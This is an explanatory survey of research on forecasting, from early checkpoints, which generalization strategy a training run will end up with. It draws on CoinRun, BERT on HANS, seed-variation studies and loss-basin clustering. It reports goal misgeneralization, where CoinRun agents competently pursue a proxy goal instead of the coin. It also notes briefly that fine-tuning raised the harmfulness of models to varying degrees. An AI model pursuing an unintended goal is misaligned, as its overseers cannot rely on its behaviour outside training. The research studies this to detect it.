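# Predicting which generalization strategy a training run will adopt from early checkpoints

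## What does it mean to predict a run's generalization strategy?

Predicting a run's generalization strategy means forecasting, while a neural network is still training, which of several possible rules the finished network will follow on unfamiliar inputs. The question arises because networks with the same training data and test scores can follow different rules, even if only the random numbers used in training differ.

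A neural network is a program built from layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, or weight, and the weights determine what the network does with any input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an algorithm adjusts the weights during training when the network makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. The loss is a number that measures how bad the mistakes are, and training reduces it step by step. A run is one complete training process, from the starting weights to the final ones. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during the run.

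The initial values of new weights and the order of the training examples are random in a training run. A computer derives both from one number, the seed. If a developer changes only the seed, the new run has the same data, design and procedure but ends with different weights.

Developers usually test a finished network on examples they held back from the training data. This is an in-distribution test, because its inputs come from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution test takes its inputs from a different source, such as X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training data. A high in-distribution score is good evidence that the network will do well on more inputs of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it will do well on any others.

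### Several rules can fit the same training data

CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), illustrates the difficulty. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle ends the attempt, and the coin is the only reward. An agent (here, a network that chooses the character's moves) learns the game by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

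Suppose a trained agent gets the coin in nearly every level. It may have learned either to fetch the coin or to run right. Both rules earn the same reward on these levels, and *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, treats "get the coin" and "go to the right" as equivalent reward functions there. Testing the agent on a million new levels from the same generator would not show which rule it learned, because the coin is at the right end in all of them.

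In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated the two rules by moving the coin. They trained agents with the coin always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent outside its training distribution keeps its capabilities but pursues an unintended goal. An agent that can no longer dodge obstacles has also failed to generalize, but that is a capability failure.

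"Run right" was only one explanation of what the agents did, since they might have been heading for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. Yet the critic, a part of the trained system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Researchers therefore have to draw up and test the list of candidate rules, and even one trained system may not fit a single rule.

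The general name for this ambiguity is underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions.

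D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from the more familiar problem of data on which the most accurate rule is a flawed one. In one set of skin images, for example, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so the most accurate network on that data had to use them, and every run would share the defect. When a problem is underspecified, a sound rule is just as accurate as a flawed one, but nothing in the training or the ordinary test favours it, so the symptom is variation between runs. They looked for this variation in vision, medical imaging, language and health-record systems by changing arbitrary choices such as the seed and then running specially designed tests, and they found it in every application.

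The coin game shows the ambiguity well but is a poor example of variation, because Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across multiple seeds. Anyone who had seen how a few of those runs ended could have predicted the next one. The behaviour was probably consistent because of inductive bias, the tendency of a network design and training method to favour some rules over others.

Forecasting is hard when runs that differ only in their random seed generalize differently. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small networks on statements about geometric relations, such as distances, among 5,175 cities, and changed only the seed. The final losses fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each network (trained it further) to compute angles between cities. Each fine-tuning problem used cities that were either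 all in the Americas or all outside them, and the out-of-distribution test mixed the two groups. Median accuracy was 0.89 on the unmixed problems, but on the mixed ones it ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 depending on the run. These scores show that the runs generalized differently, but they don't identify the rule each run used.

### Strategies and goals

Several rules can fit the same training data but disagree on out-of-distribution inputs. A network's generalization strategy is the rule that best describes what it does on those inputs. A rule that relies on a surface regularity and fails where that regularity breaks is a heuristic, or shortcut. To find out which strategy a network follows, researchers test it on a diagnostic set, which contains inputs where the candidate rules give different answers. For the coin game, levels with randomly placed coins are a diagnostic set.

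Similar cases occur in language tasks. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) studies networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog was scared by the cat" does not follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a network that only checks for shared words may answer that it does. Sentence pairs like this reveal the shortcut, which ordinary test pairs rarely do.

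When the trained system is an agent, researchers tend to call its generalization strategy a goal. A goal hypothesis is one of several candidate goals that would each explain the agent's behaviour in training but predict different behaviour elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an account that covers both terms. Two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data but differ on the test data, and which one a run ends with depends on inductive biases and on random effects such as the initial weights. The account requires only that the agent's behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, so the agent need not have a desire or any internal representation of a goal. Saying that an agent's goal is to run right is therefore shorthand for a rule that predicts its moves.

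A run's strategy may fall between the candidates. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent gathers apples for reward and picks up shields to defend against monsters. Monsters were almost always around during the short training episodes, so preferring shields at all times did about as well as preferring them only in danger. In longer test episodes, once the monsters were gone, the agent's behaviour fell between the two. A forecast for such an agent would have to predict where between the two strategies its behaviour would fall.

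The mix of training levels affects how easily an agent can learn and keep a wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) divide levels into those where pursuing the proxy goal (running right) is also best for the true goal (getting the coin) and those where it can reduce reward. They prove that if levels of the second kind are rare enough in training, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere still counts as nearly optimal. Training that stops at "nearly optimal" can therefore leave such an agent unchanged, though the theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, their agents pursued it far more often in the test. A forecast learned from runs on one mix of levels may therefore fail on runs with another.

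### Stating the forecasting problem

A forecast of a run's strategy is made at some step t in training. The predictor may use only what the run has produced up to that step, which includes the weights, the activations (the values of the network's units on given inputs), and training statistics such as the loss or the size of recent weight changes. It can also learn from other runs that have already finished. The target is the strategy of the final checkpoint, which researchers determine afterwards with a diagnostic set. The distance from step t to the end of the run is called the horizon. It matters as much as accuracy because stopping a bad run one-tenth of the way through training saves most of its compute, while stopping it just before the end saves almost none.

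Accuracy also means little without a baseline, the crudest of which is to always predict the most common outcome. Only 15 of Yang and Park's 278 runs (5.4%) reached their top two grades of generalization, so predicting that no run would reach them would be right almost 95% of the time but would find none of the good runs. A fairer test is whether a method picks out good runs more often than chance. The tenth of runs with the lowest pretraining loss included 2 good runs out of 27, no better than a random draw. Yang and Park also tried a linear probe, a simple readout fitted to each pretrained network's activations before any fine-tuning. The tenth of runs with the best probe scores included 7 good runs out of 27, clearly above the base rate. The probe still missed more than half of the good runs, and there were too few good runs for the direct comparison between probe and loss to be statistically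 conclusive.

A tougher baseline is persistence, which means testing the checkpoint at step t and assuming that nothing will change. Yang and Park did something close to this with 266 runs. They fine-tuned each run from the checkpoint where its held-out loss first reached a fixed value, then compared the result with that from the final checkpoint. The correlation was 0.84. Some of that agreement may arise because some of the checkpoints came late in training, since runs reached the fixed loss anywhere from step 230,000 to the end of training at step 656,000. Even so, a sophisticated predictor that cannot beat persistence needs another advantage, such as not requiring a diagnostic set.

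One can also forecast a run's strategy without looking at the run. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. They then predicted which of two objects an agent would go for in a new maze, using only its training pipeline (the sequence of goals and distracting objects). Such a method makes the same prediction for two runs that differ only in seed. It can capture what the pipeline makes likely, but a forecast from checkpoints would have to supply what it misses because of the seed.

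### Detection, outcome and timing

Three tasks go by the name of prediction in this literature, and it is easy to take success at one for success at another.

Detection means determining which strategy a checkpoint follows now. For the coin agent, moving the coin and watching where the agent goes is enough. Detection can be difficult when nobody has thought of the right diagnostic set, but it involves no claim about the future. An agent that runs right halfway through training might still learn to fetch the coin.

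Forecasting the outcome means predicting which strategy the run will end with. The checkpoint's current behaviour is only one piece of evidence for this, and it is sometimes useless. Early in training, an agent may be unable to reach either the coin or the wall, so there is no strategy to detect, even though its weights might already favour one outcome.

Forecasting the timing means predicting when a failure will appear. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, gives an unusually complete statement of this task. Small networks learn to sort handwritten digits into low and high, and a single coloured pixel in each training image reveals the correct class. In many runs, accuracy on clean images, which lack the pixel, eventually falls more than five percentage points below accuracy on images with it and stays there. The predictor uses statistics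 from the latest 100 training steps, none of them computed on clean images, to forecast whether that gap will open within the next 200 steps. Monin's baseline uses only how long training has lasted. On a balanced set of cases, it scored 0.50, the same as guessing, while the full predictor scored 0.74 on held-out runs.

Monin's predictor learned only from runs that degraded, and the other runs were used only to count false alarms. It was therefore tested mainly on detecting an approaching failure in runs that eventually fail, which is quite different from predicting at the outset which runs will fail.

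Forecasting a network's weights is also a different problem from predicting its strategy. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) measures how well a network's recent weight changes predict its next ones, typically five saved checkpoints ahead. An accurate forecast would give the network's approximate weights in the near future, but someone would still have to work out what a network with those weights does when the coin moves.

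### The loss surface

The idea that position might reveal strategy comes from a geometric picture of training. In a network with only two weights, every pair of values is a point on a map, and the loss is the height of the ground at that point. This landscape is called the loss surface, and training moves downhill on it from a random starting point. Real networks have millions of weights or more, so their map has too many dimensions to draw, but each setting of the weights is still a point with a height.

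An agent that fetches the coin and an agent that runs right can both have the same low loss on the original coin levels, which is the underspecification problem again. However, they have different parameters, so one can ask how the loss changes between them in parameter space.

The simplest way to compare two runs of the same network design is to measure the loss along the straight line between their final weights. Points on this line are mixtures of the two sets of weights, such as nine parts of one to one part of the other, then eight to two, and so on. Each mixture is a complete set of weights, so one can run it as a network and measure its loss. The two networks have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low for every mixture, and a loss barrier separates them if it rises in the middle. A basin is a region of low loss in which all the networks are connected to one another in this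 way.

Measuring barrier heights takes only in-distribution data, with no diagnostic set. Juneja and colleagues found that text classifiers with similar results on diagnostic sets tended to share a basin, and that barriers tended to separate them from classifiers that generalized differently. They also saw some runs become more firmly attached to their basin as training continued, and suggested that connections between networks early in training may predict the heuristics they end with.

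## How differently do runs that differ only in seed generalize?

The best-known evidence that the seed alone can change a network's strategy comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019; formally published in 2020). The experiment used BERT, a language model that learns general English through pretraining on a large body of text. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on the same task, each time adding a new classifier, a small final layer that produces the answer. Only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples differed, so the 100 runs started with almost all their weights identical.

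The task was natural language inference. The network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. The training pairs came from MNLI, a large collection that covers many kinds of English. For example, one MNLI pair has the premise "You outwitted me" and the contradictory hypothesis "You have never outwitted me".

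On 9,815 other pairs from the same source, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs chose the same label for 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 runs got the same 6,526 pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

### What the diagnostic set revealed

McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a diagnostic set for three heuristics that a network could easily learn from MNLI. Each heuristic gives the right answer on some HANS pairs and the wrong answer on others. A network that always follows the heuristic will answer "entailment" every time, so it will score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

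| Heuristic | Rule | Pair on which the rule fails | Accuracy of the 100 runs where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 5% to 55% |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1% to 14% |
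| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 3% to 24% |

Every run scored at least 93% on cases where the heuristics gave the right answer. Most runs did badly when the heuristics were wrong, but on lexical overlap some did far worse than others. The widest differences were in that category, where accuracy on pairs that swap the subject and object (for example, the doctor and the lawyer) ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%.

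Some results, however, varied little across seeds. No run got more than 4% of passive pairs right when the first sentence did not entail the second, as with "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". Even the best run scored only 55% on the category as a whole, barely above the 50% that guessing would give, so the runs did not divide neatly into those that used the lexical-overlap heuristic and those that followed the grammar.

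Researchers had seen similar variation before, but mainly on artificial tasks whose designers deliberately left certain examples out of the training set. MNLI is a dataset of ordinary English that nobody designed to be ambiguous.

McCoy and colleagues thought the runs probably generalized differently because the loss surface has many local minima (low points from which every small step leads uphill). They suggested that the network isn't biased toward any one of these minima, so the initial weights and the order of examples determine which one a run reaches. As remedies, they proposed models with stronger inductive biases or training data that covers more grammatical constructions.

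The experiment measured only the networks' answers, so it did not test this explanation. Runs that stopped at different places in one broad, flat region of low loss could also have produced those answers. Telling these possibilities apart requires measuring the loss at weights between those of the runs, as Juneja and colleagues later did when they looked for basins.

### Repeating pretraining adds variation

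McCoy and colleagues also guessed that runs would vary even more if each had its own pretraining. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which made it possible to check this. Two MNLI runs agreed on 93.6% of ordinary pairs when they shared a pretrained copy and on 90.1% when they did not. On HANS pairs where the heuristics fail, the drop was larger, from 88.3% to 81.9%. Accuracy on those pairs varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed.

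Yang and Park found a similar result with the city networks described earlier. They fine-tuned seven of their pretrained networks with 14 seeds each. For most of the seven, changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed. Only networks near the threshold of generalizing were sensitive to the fine-tuning seed.

To find out what made a pretraining run good, Yang and Park then combined the initial weights of ten runs with one another's data orders. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights would do with another data order, or how well its data order would do with other initial weights, so a good outcome depended on the combination. A list of initial weights that had done well would therefore be little use for forecasting, and a predictor probably has to observe some of the training.

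### Most variation on ordinary tests is noise

Small differences in test scores can also arise by chance, because any test set is a sample. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, examined this with 60,000 full-length training runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The best and worst runs differed in test score by 1.4 percentage points. To see whether the best runs were really better, Jordan split the test images into two halves. Runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other half.

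If a run's errors on different images are independent, the variance of the test error across runs is the sum of p(1 − p) over all n test images, divided by n², where p is the fraction of runs that get a given image wrong. For the CIFAR-10 runs, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the actual figure was 0.149.

Jordan proved that any variance beyond the prediction, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of how much the runs truly differ on the whole distribution. The resulting standard deviation was 0.033 points for runs with 64 passes through the training data and 0.52 points for runs with 4. Briefly trained networks can therefore differ in quality even when fully trained ones hardly do, although Jordan's short runs were complete trainings and not early checkpoints of the long ones.

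A rough version of the same check works for the BERT runs. On average, two runs disagreed on 6.9% of MNLI labels. If errors were independent, this would give accuracy on the 9,815 pairs a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points, and the best and worst of 100 runs would typically differ by a little under one point. The actual gap was 1.2 points, so noise could explain most of it, but noise could not explain a 50-point gap on lexical overlap.

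### Shifted tests reveal real differences

Jordan found that real differences between runs grew when the test images came from a different distribution. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the true standard deviation between runs was 0.034 points on ordinary test images, 0.071 on a second test set meant to match the first, and 0.257 on a set of sketches. The effect is real but tiny beside the differences on HANS, which consists of examples chosen to separate rival strategies. A change of distribution does not by itself produce such strategies.

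Runs that did well on one shifted test also did little better than other runs on another. Jordan compared results on the sketches with those on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects photographed in unusual conditions, and found no significant correlation. The only sizeable correlation was between two sets that both contain many sketch-like images, and even there one score accounted for 14% of the variance in the other. A forecast that a run will "generalize well" is therefore too vague, because a run can by chance do well on one kind of unfamiliar input and poorly on another.

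Unstable training is an exception to the finding about ordinary tests. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The true standard deviation across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model but 2.08 for the larger one, whose fine-tuning was already known to be erratic. Some of the larger model's runs really were worse than others, even on familiar inputs.

Jordan also measured how small a change can make two runs diverge. In pairs of CIFAR-10 runs with the same seed, one network had a single initial weight multiplied by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, almost as many as networks with different seeds (5.19%). Predicting a network's answers to individual images from its starting weights therefore looks hopeless on this task. A strategy that affects many answers at once might still be predictable, just as overall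 accuracy is.

### Language-model pretraining is stable on benchmarks

BERT is small and old by current standards, and most newer language models learn by predicting the next word. To measure how much seeds matter for such models, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 pretraining runs of the Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. On four of the eight multiple-choice benchmarks tested, every model did about as well as guessing. On the other four, final accuracy was generally consistent between runs of the same size. Only two runs stood out as failures, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in training loss.

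The individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Runs of the same size ended at about 0.5, so two runs with nearly equal scores could get different questions right, much like Jordan's image classifiers. Agreement was higher early in training, at about 0.7, probably because the models all began with the same wrong default answers. Early similarity between runs doesn't necessarily mean they will end up alike.

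These benchmarks were not diagnostic sets, so they could not show whether the runs followed different rules. Yang and Park's later experiment with two of the sizes suggests that the benchmarks might have missed differences between runs. Yang and Park fine-tuned the ten models of each size on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts the model had learned separately. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for models with 160 million weights, and from 0.30 to 0.54 for those with 410 million. The two failed runs may account for some of the wider range at the larger size, but no runs failed at the smaller size.

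### Seeds matter most when outcomes are closely balanced

The seed matters little when the data and network design strongly favour one outcome, and a great deal when two outcomes are almost equally likely. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed this shift in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by varying the data. They randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. They then continued its training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

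With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most runs never learned to answer in the required format and scored near zero. With more than 20%, all 80 runs learned it. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. This split was not visible in the overall training loss, which had a single smooth peak in its distribution across seeds. Resetting two layers is a low-compute substitute for full pretraining, and answering in the right format is more a capability than a strategy, but the experiment shows that the effect of changing the seed can depend heavily on the data mixture.

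Image models can split in the same way. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes networks that learned to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same. Runs in each setup started from the same pretrained weights, so only the order and grouping of the training examples varied between seeds. In the two setups that generalized best, one or two seeds out of five did much worse than the rest on all three unfamiliar test sets.

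Larger models do not always vary less across seeds. On Zhao and colleagues' 10% mixture, a Qwen model three times the size learned the format with every seed, but its runs split into clusters when the proportion of exam questions was lower. In their grammar experiments, deeper networks were more likely than shallow ones to split between two opposite rules. Increasing size can therefore change the mixture at which runs split, or make a second consistent rule learnable.

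Seeds can also affect how strongly a behaviour appears without changing its direction. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), every fine-tuned model became more harmful than its original. The procedure was enough to predict this rise, but not its exact size. In the most variable case, a Llama model with a billion weights could score anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed, though some of that range came from randomness in generating the answers.

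Much larger models can also be stable across seeds in some behaviours and unstable in others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on a model with 35 billion weights, fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change the researchers made to the data or training recipe. All three seeds produced reasoning entirely in Greek and of similar length, but the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

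## Can the loss surface show which heuristic a finished run learned?

Juneja and colleagues measured the loss at weights between those of the BERT runs, because the answers of the 100 runs could not show whether runs that differed on the lexical-overlap cases had ended in separate basins.

Juneja and colleagues (ICLR 2023) found large barriers between some pairs of networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT on the same task. This held for all three text tasks they studied. They reused the 100 MNLI networks, fine-tuned 100 more to spot duplicate questions, and fine-tuned 48 to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They had reason to expect a single basin, because earlier experiments with image classifiers had found no barriers between networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and many researchers regarded this as a general property of fine-tuning.

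### Measuring the loss between two networks

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the final weights of two networks. Each point on the straight line between them is a mixture

θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1.

Juneja and colleagues increased α in steps of 0.1 and measured the loss of each mixture on the same 512 randomly chosen examples.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* compared the five MNLI networks that did best on the lexical-overlap cases with the five that did worst. It interpolated between the weights of two networks at a time and measured the loss of the mixtures on ordinary MNLI pairs. The loss stayed low between two good networks and between two bad ones, but rose in the middle when one was good and the other bad. Measuring the loss of mixtures on ordinary examples can therefore reveal a difference that doesn't appear in ordinary test scores.

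The usual measure of such a rise is the barrier height. If L is the loss, then

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = the maximum over α of L(θ(α)) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)].

The part in square brackets is the height of the straight line from one endpoint's loss to the other's. Barrier height is how far the actual loss rises above that line.

This measure can miss a bump if the loss first falls. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.40, 0.30, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.40. The line between the endpoints is flat at 0.40 and the loss never exceeds it, so the barrier height is 0. But the two low points have a bump between them. To catch such cases, Juneja and colleagues defined the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier height on any stretch of the path:

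CG(θ₁, θ₂) = the maximum over β and γ of BH(θ(β), θ(γ)).

In the example, the stretch from the second point to the fourth starts and ends at 0.30 and peaks at 0.36, which gives a barrier of 0.06. Other stretches have smaller barriers. For instance, the straight line from the first point to the fourth is at about 0.33 at the third point, so the barrier there is only about 0.03. The convexity gap is the largest barrier, 0.06.

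Paths with this shape do occur. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, interpolated between image classifiers after matching up their neurons, and found that accuracy rose slightly near each end before falling toward the middle. In networks 16 times the standard width, a mixture of 90% one network and 10% the other was on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate than the first network alone. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, also found mixtures with lower loss than either endpoint, and in those cases measured the barrier from the low points inside the path.

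A small convexity gap between every pair of networks doesn't guarantee that they form a basin. Juneja and colleagues call a set of networks an ε-convex basin if the loss of any weighted average of the networks is at most ε above the same weighted average of their losses. They prove that every pair in such a basin has a convexity gap of at most ε, but the converse can fail because three networks can have low loss along the sides of the triangle between them and a hump in the middle. They plotted the loss on planes through three MNLI networks and saw a small hump even when all three generalized alike, and a much larger one when the networks differed.

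### Sorting the networks into clusters

Measuring the convexity gap for every pair of 100 networks gives 4,950 distances. Juneja and colleagues used spectral clustering to group the networks based on these distances. This method links networks more strongly when the convexity gap between them is small. It uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to give each network a few coordinates, so that strongly linked networks are close together. A simpler algorithm then splits the networks into two clusters, each with its own centre. The difference between a network's distances to the two centres gives a continuous score for how firmly it belongs to its cluster.

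Juneja and colleagues used no diagnostic set in any of these steps, and only afterwards checked whether the clusters matched the diagnostic results. The last column of the table below gives the difference between the two cluster averages, divided by the standard deviation of the larger cluster.

| Task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | Ordinary pairs | 0.844 | 0.839 | 2.5 |
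| MNLI (accuracy) | Lexical-overlap cases from HANS | 0.301 | 0.096 | 1.9 |
| QQP (F1) | Ordinary pairs | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.0 |
| QQP (F1) | PAWS-QQP | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.4 |
| CoLA (correlation) | Sentences from the same sources | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.1 |
| CoLA (correlation) | Sentences from other sources | 0.537 | 0.576 | −2.6 |

The MNLI result is the clearest. Twelve of the 100 networks formed the smaller cluster, and they averaged 9.6% on lexical-overlap cases where the heuristic gives the wrong answer, against 30.1% for the other 88. All 12 scored below about 16%, but scores in the larger cluster varied widely, so some of its networks probably did almost as badly. Being in the smaller cluster was therefore good evidence that a network relied on lexical overlap, but being in the larger one was weaker evidence that it did not.

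Juneja and colleagues concluded that the 12 networks treat a sentence as a bag of words, ignoring its grammar, while the other 88 take grammar into account. Even so, the 88 networks' average of 30% is worse than guessing. They also tended to do worse than the 12 on the constituent cases, where the second sentence is a grammatical unit of the first but does not follow from it. Juneja and colleagues suggest that a network has to recognize grammatical units before it can wrongly assume that they follow. This explanation is incomplete, because the second sentence also repeats words from the first, so a network that strictly followed the overlap rule would fail there too. The cluster names are therefore best read as rough descriptions of tendencies.

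The task in QQP is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. Its diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains pairs with the words rearranged, which can change the meaning, as in "Are cats smarter than dogs?" and "Are dogs smarter than cats?" F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many duplicates a network finds with how often it is right when it reports one. The clusters' F1 scores on PAWS-QQP differed by only 0.012. Scores varied so little within each cluster that the difference is probably real, but the two groups hardly seem to follow different rules. If we correctly predicted a network's cluster, we would still know little about how it handles rearranged questions.

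CoLA consists of example sentences from linguistics publications, labeled as acceptable ("Betsy buttered the toast") or unacceptable ("Betsy buttered at the toast"). The out-of-distribution test uses sentences from different publications, and the score is a correlation with the right answers, where 0 is no better than chance. One of the 48 networks accounted for all the substantial convexity gaps. Unlike the isolated MNLI networks, it generalized better than every other network, though its in-distribution score was almost exactly average. This fits the idea that barriers accompany differences in strategy, but it is a single case, and Juneja and colleagues chose the training script for this task because it produced more pronounced barriers than the one they used elsewhere.

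Across the three tasks, a cluster's position does not reliably indicate how well its models generalize. The isolated cluster generalized poorly on MNLI but well on CoLA. Someone who finds two clusters on a new task still has to run a diagnostic test on at least a few models from each to learn how each cluster generalizes.

A cluster doesn't determine the behaviour of every possible network inside it either. Mixtures of two bag-of-words MNLI networks had noticeably lower loss on lexical-overlap cases than the networks themselves, though the mixtures' accuracy was not consistently higher. The region therefore contains networks with lower loss on these cases than the ones training found. Cluster membership is informative about the networks that ordinary training tends to reach, which is what a forecaster needs, but not about all the weights nearby.

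### Plain distance also separates the clusters

One rival explanation is that networks generalize badly when they end in sharp minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly. Juneja and colleagues measured sharpness by searching a tiny box around each network's weights for the highest loss. Sharpness was a much worse predictor of accuracy on the lexical-overlap cases than cluster membership.

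Barrier height did better than sharpness but worse than the convexity gap. When clusters were based on barrier height, the correlation between a network's cluster score and its lexical-overlap accuracy had a magnitude of 0.49. With the convexity gap, it was 0.65 when Juneja and colleagues used only 256 examples per mixture, and higher with the full 512. Halving the number of examples did not change any network's cluster. The relation with lexical-overlap accuracy was also strong when they measured the loss on training data, so the method does not need held-out examples.

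Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two sets of weights, is a more serious alternative. It produced very clear clusters on MNLI and QQP that also predicted scores on the diagnostic sets, and computing it requires no data. The barriers may therefore be incidental. If every network lay on the rim of one perfectly round hill, for example, the barrier between any two would depend only on the distance between them.

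Juneja and colleagues checked this by plotting distance against convexity gap. For a given increase in the gap, distance increased more between networks in the same cluster than between networks in different clusters. A round hill would produce the same relation for all pairs, so the surface has more structure than a round hill. But they allow that basins may matter only because they push networks apart, and that distance may be the property most closely tied to strategy. Their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

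In other settings, the distance between two networks doesn't always indicate whether there is a barrier between them. Hepburn and colleagues found simple image networks that had no barrier between them even though they were nearly orthogonal, about as dissimilar as two random directions. They also found that deeper networks could be highly similar and still have a barrier between them. A method based on distance alone might therefore work for fine-tuned BERT but fail for another kind of network.

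### The clusters also differ in ordinary accuracy

A sceptic could say that the clusters merely separate good networks from slightly worse ones. The bag-of-words networks were half a percentage point less accurate on ordinary MNLI pairs, and accuracy on ordinary inputs is often correlated with accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

Juneja and colleagues reply that the clusters overlap less on the diagnostic set. Even the best bag-of-words network fell 1.3 standard deviations below the other cluster's average on lexical overlap, but only 1.0 below it on ordinary pairs. This comparison depends on the measure, however. The gap between the two clusters' averages is larger on ordinary pairs (2.5 standard deviations against 1.9), and on QQP it is about three times as large. A cutoff on ordinary accuracy would identify all 12 bag-of-words networks, but probably also include some of the other 88. Any forecast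 that uses barriers should have to beat this much simpler method.

This comparison may unfairly favor ordinary accuracy. The test labels for these tasks are not public, so Juneja and colleagues measured both accuracy and the convexity gaps on the same validation set. Some of the agreement between the two measures could come from quirks of that set.

The constituent cases are better evidence that the clusters reflect more than quality. Networks that did well on these cases tended to do worse on ordinary MNLI pairs and to belong to the bag-of-words cluster. If that cluster simply contained the weaker networks, we would expect them to do worse on the constituent cases too. There is no comparable evidence for QQP, and Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that rearranged words may not be the real difference between the two groups.

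### Pretraining and the classifier head affect the clusters

RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with slightly different settings. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI, it did much better than BERT on the lexical-overlap cases. The barriers between RoBERTa runs were about as large as those between BERT runs, but the networks did not form clear clusters. Spectral clustering still split them into two groups because it always returns the number of groups requested. A forecaster would therefore need to check that the clusters are real before using them, and models with better pretraining may not have any.

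The clusters also depend on how fine-tuning starts. The random weights of each MNLI run's new classifier head influence the first changes to the rest of the network. When Juneja and colleagues trained the head alone before fine-tuning the whole network, the barriers became much smaller and the strong clusters disappeared, apart from a slight outlier, while accuracy on lexical overlap shifted a little. They had expected this because training only the head is a convex problem with a single basin that every run should reach, so all the runs then begin full fine-tuning from nearly the same place.

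But the random head can't be the whole cause. The CoLA networks started with identical heads and differed only in the order of the training examples, yet one still ended up separate from the others.

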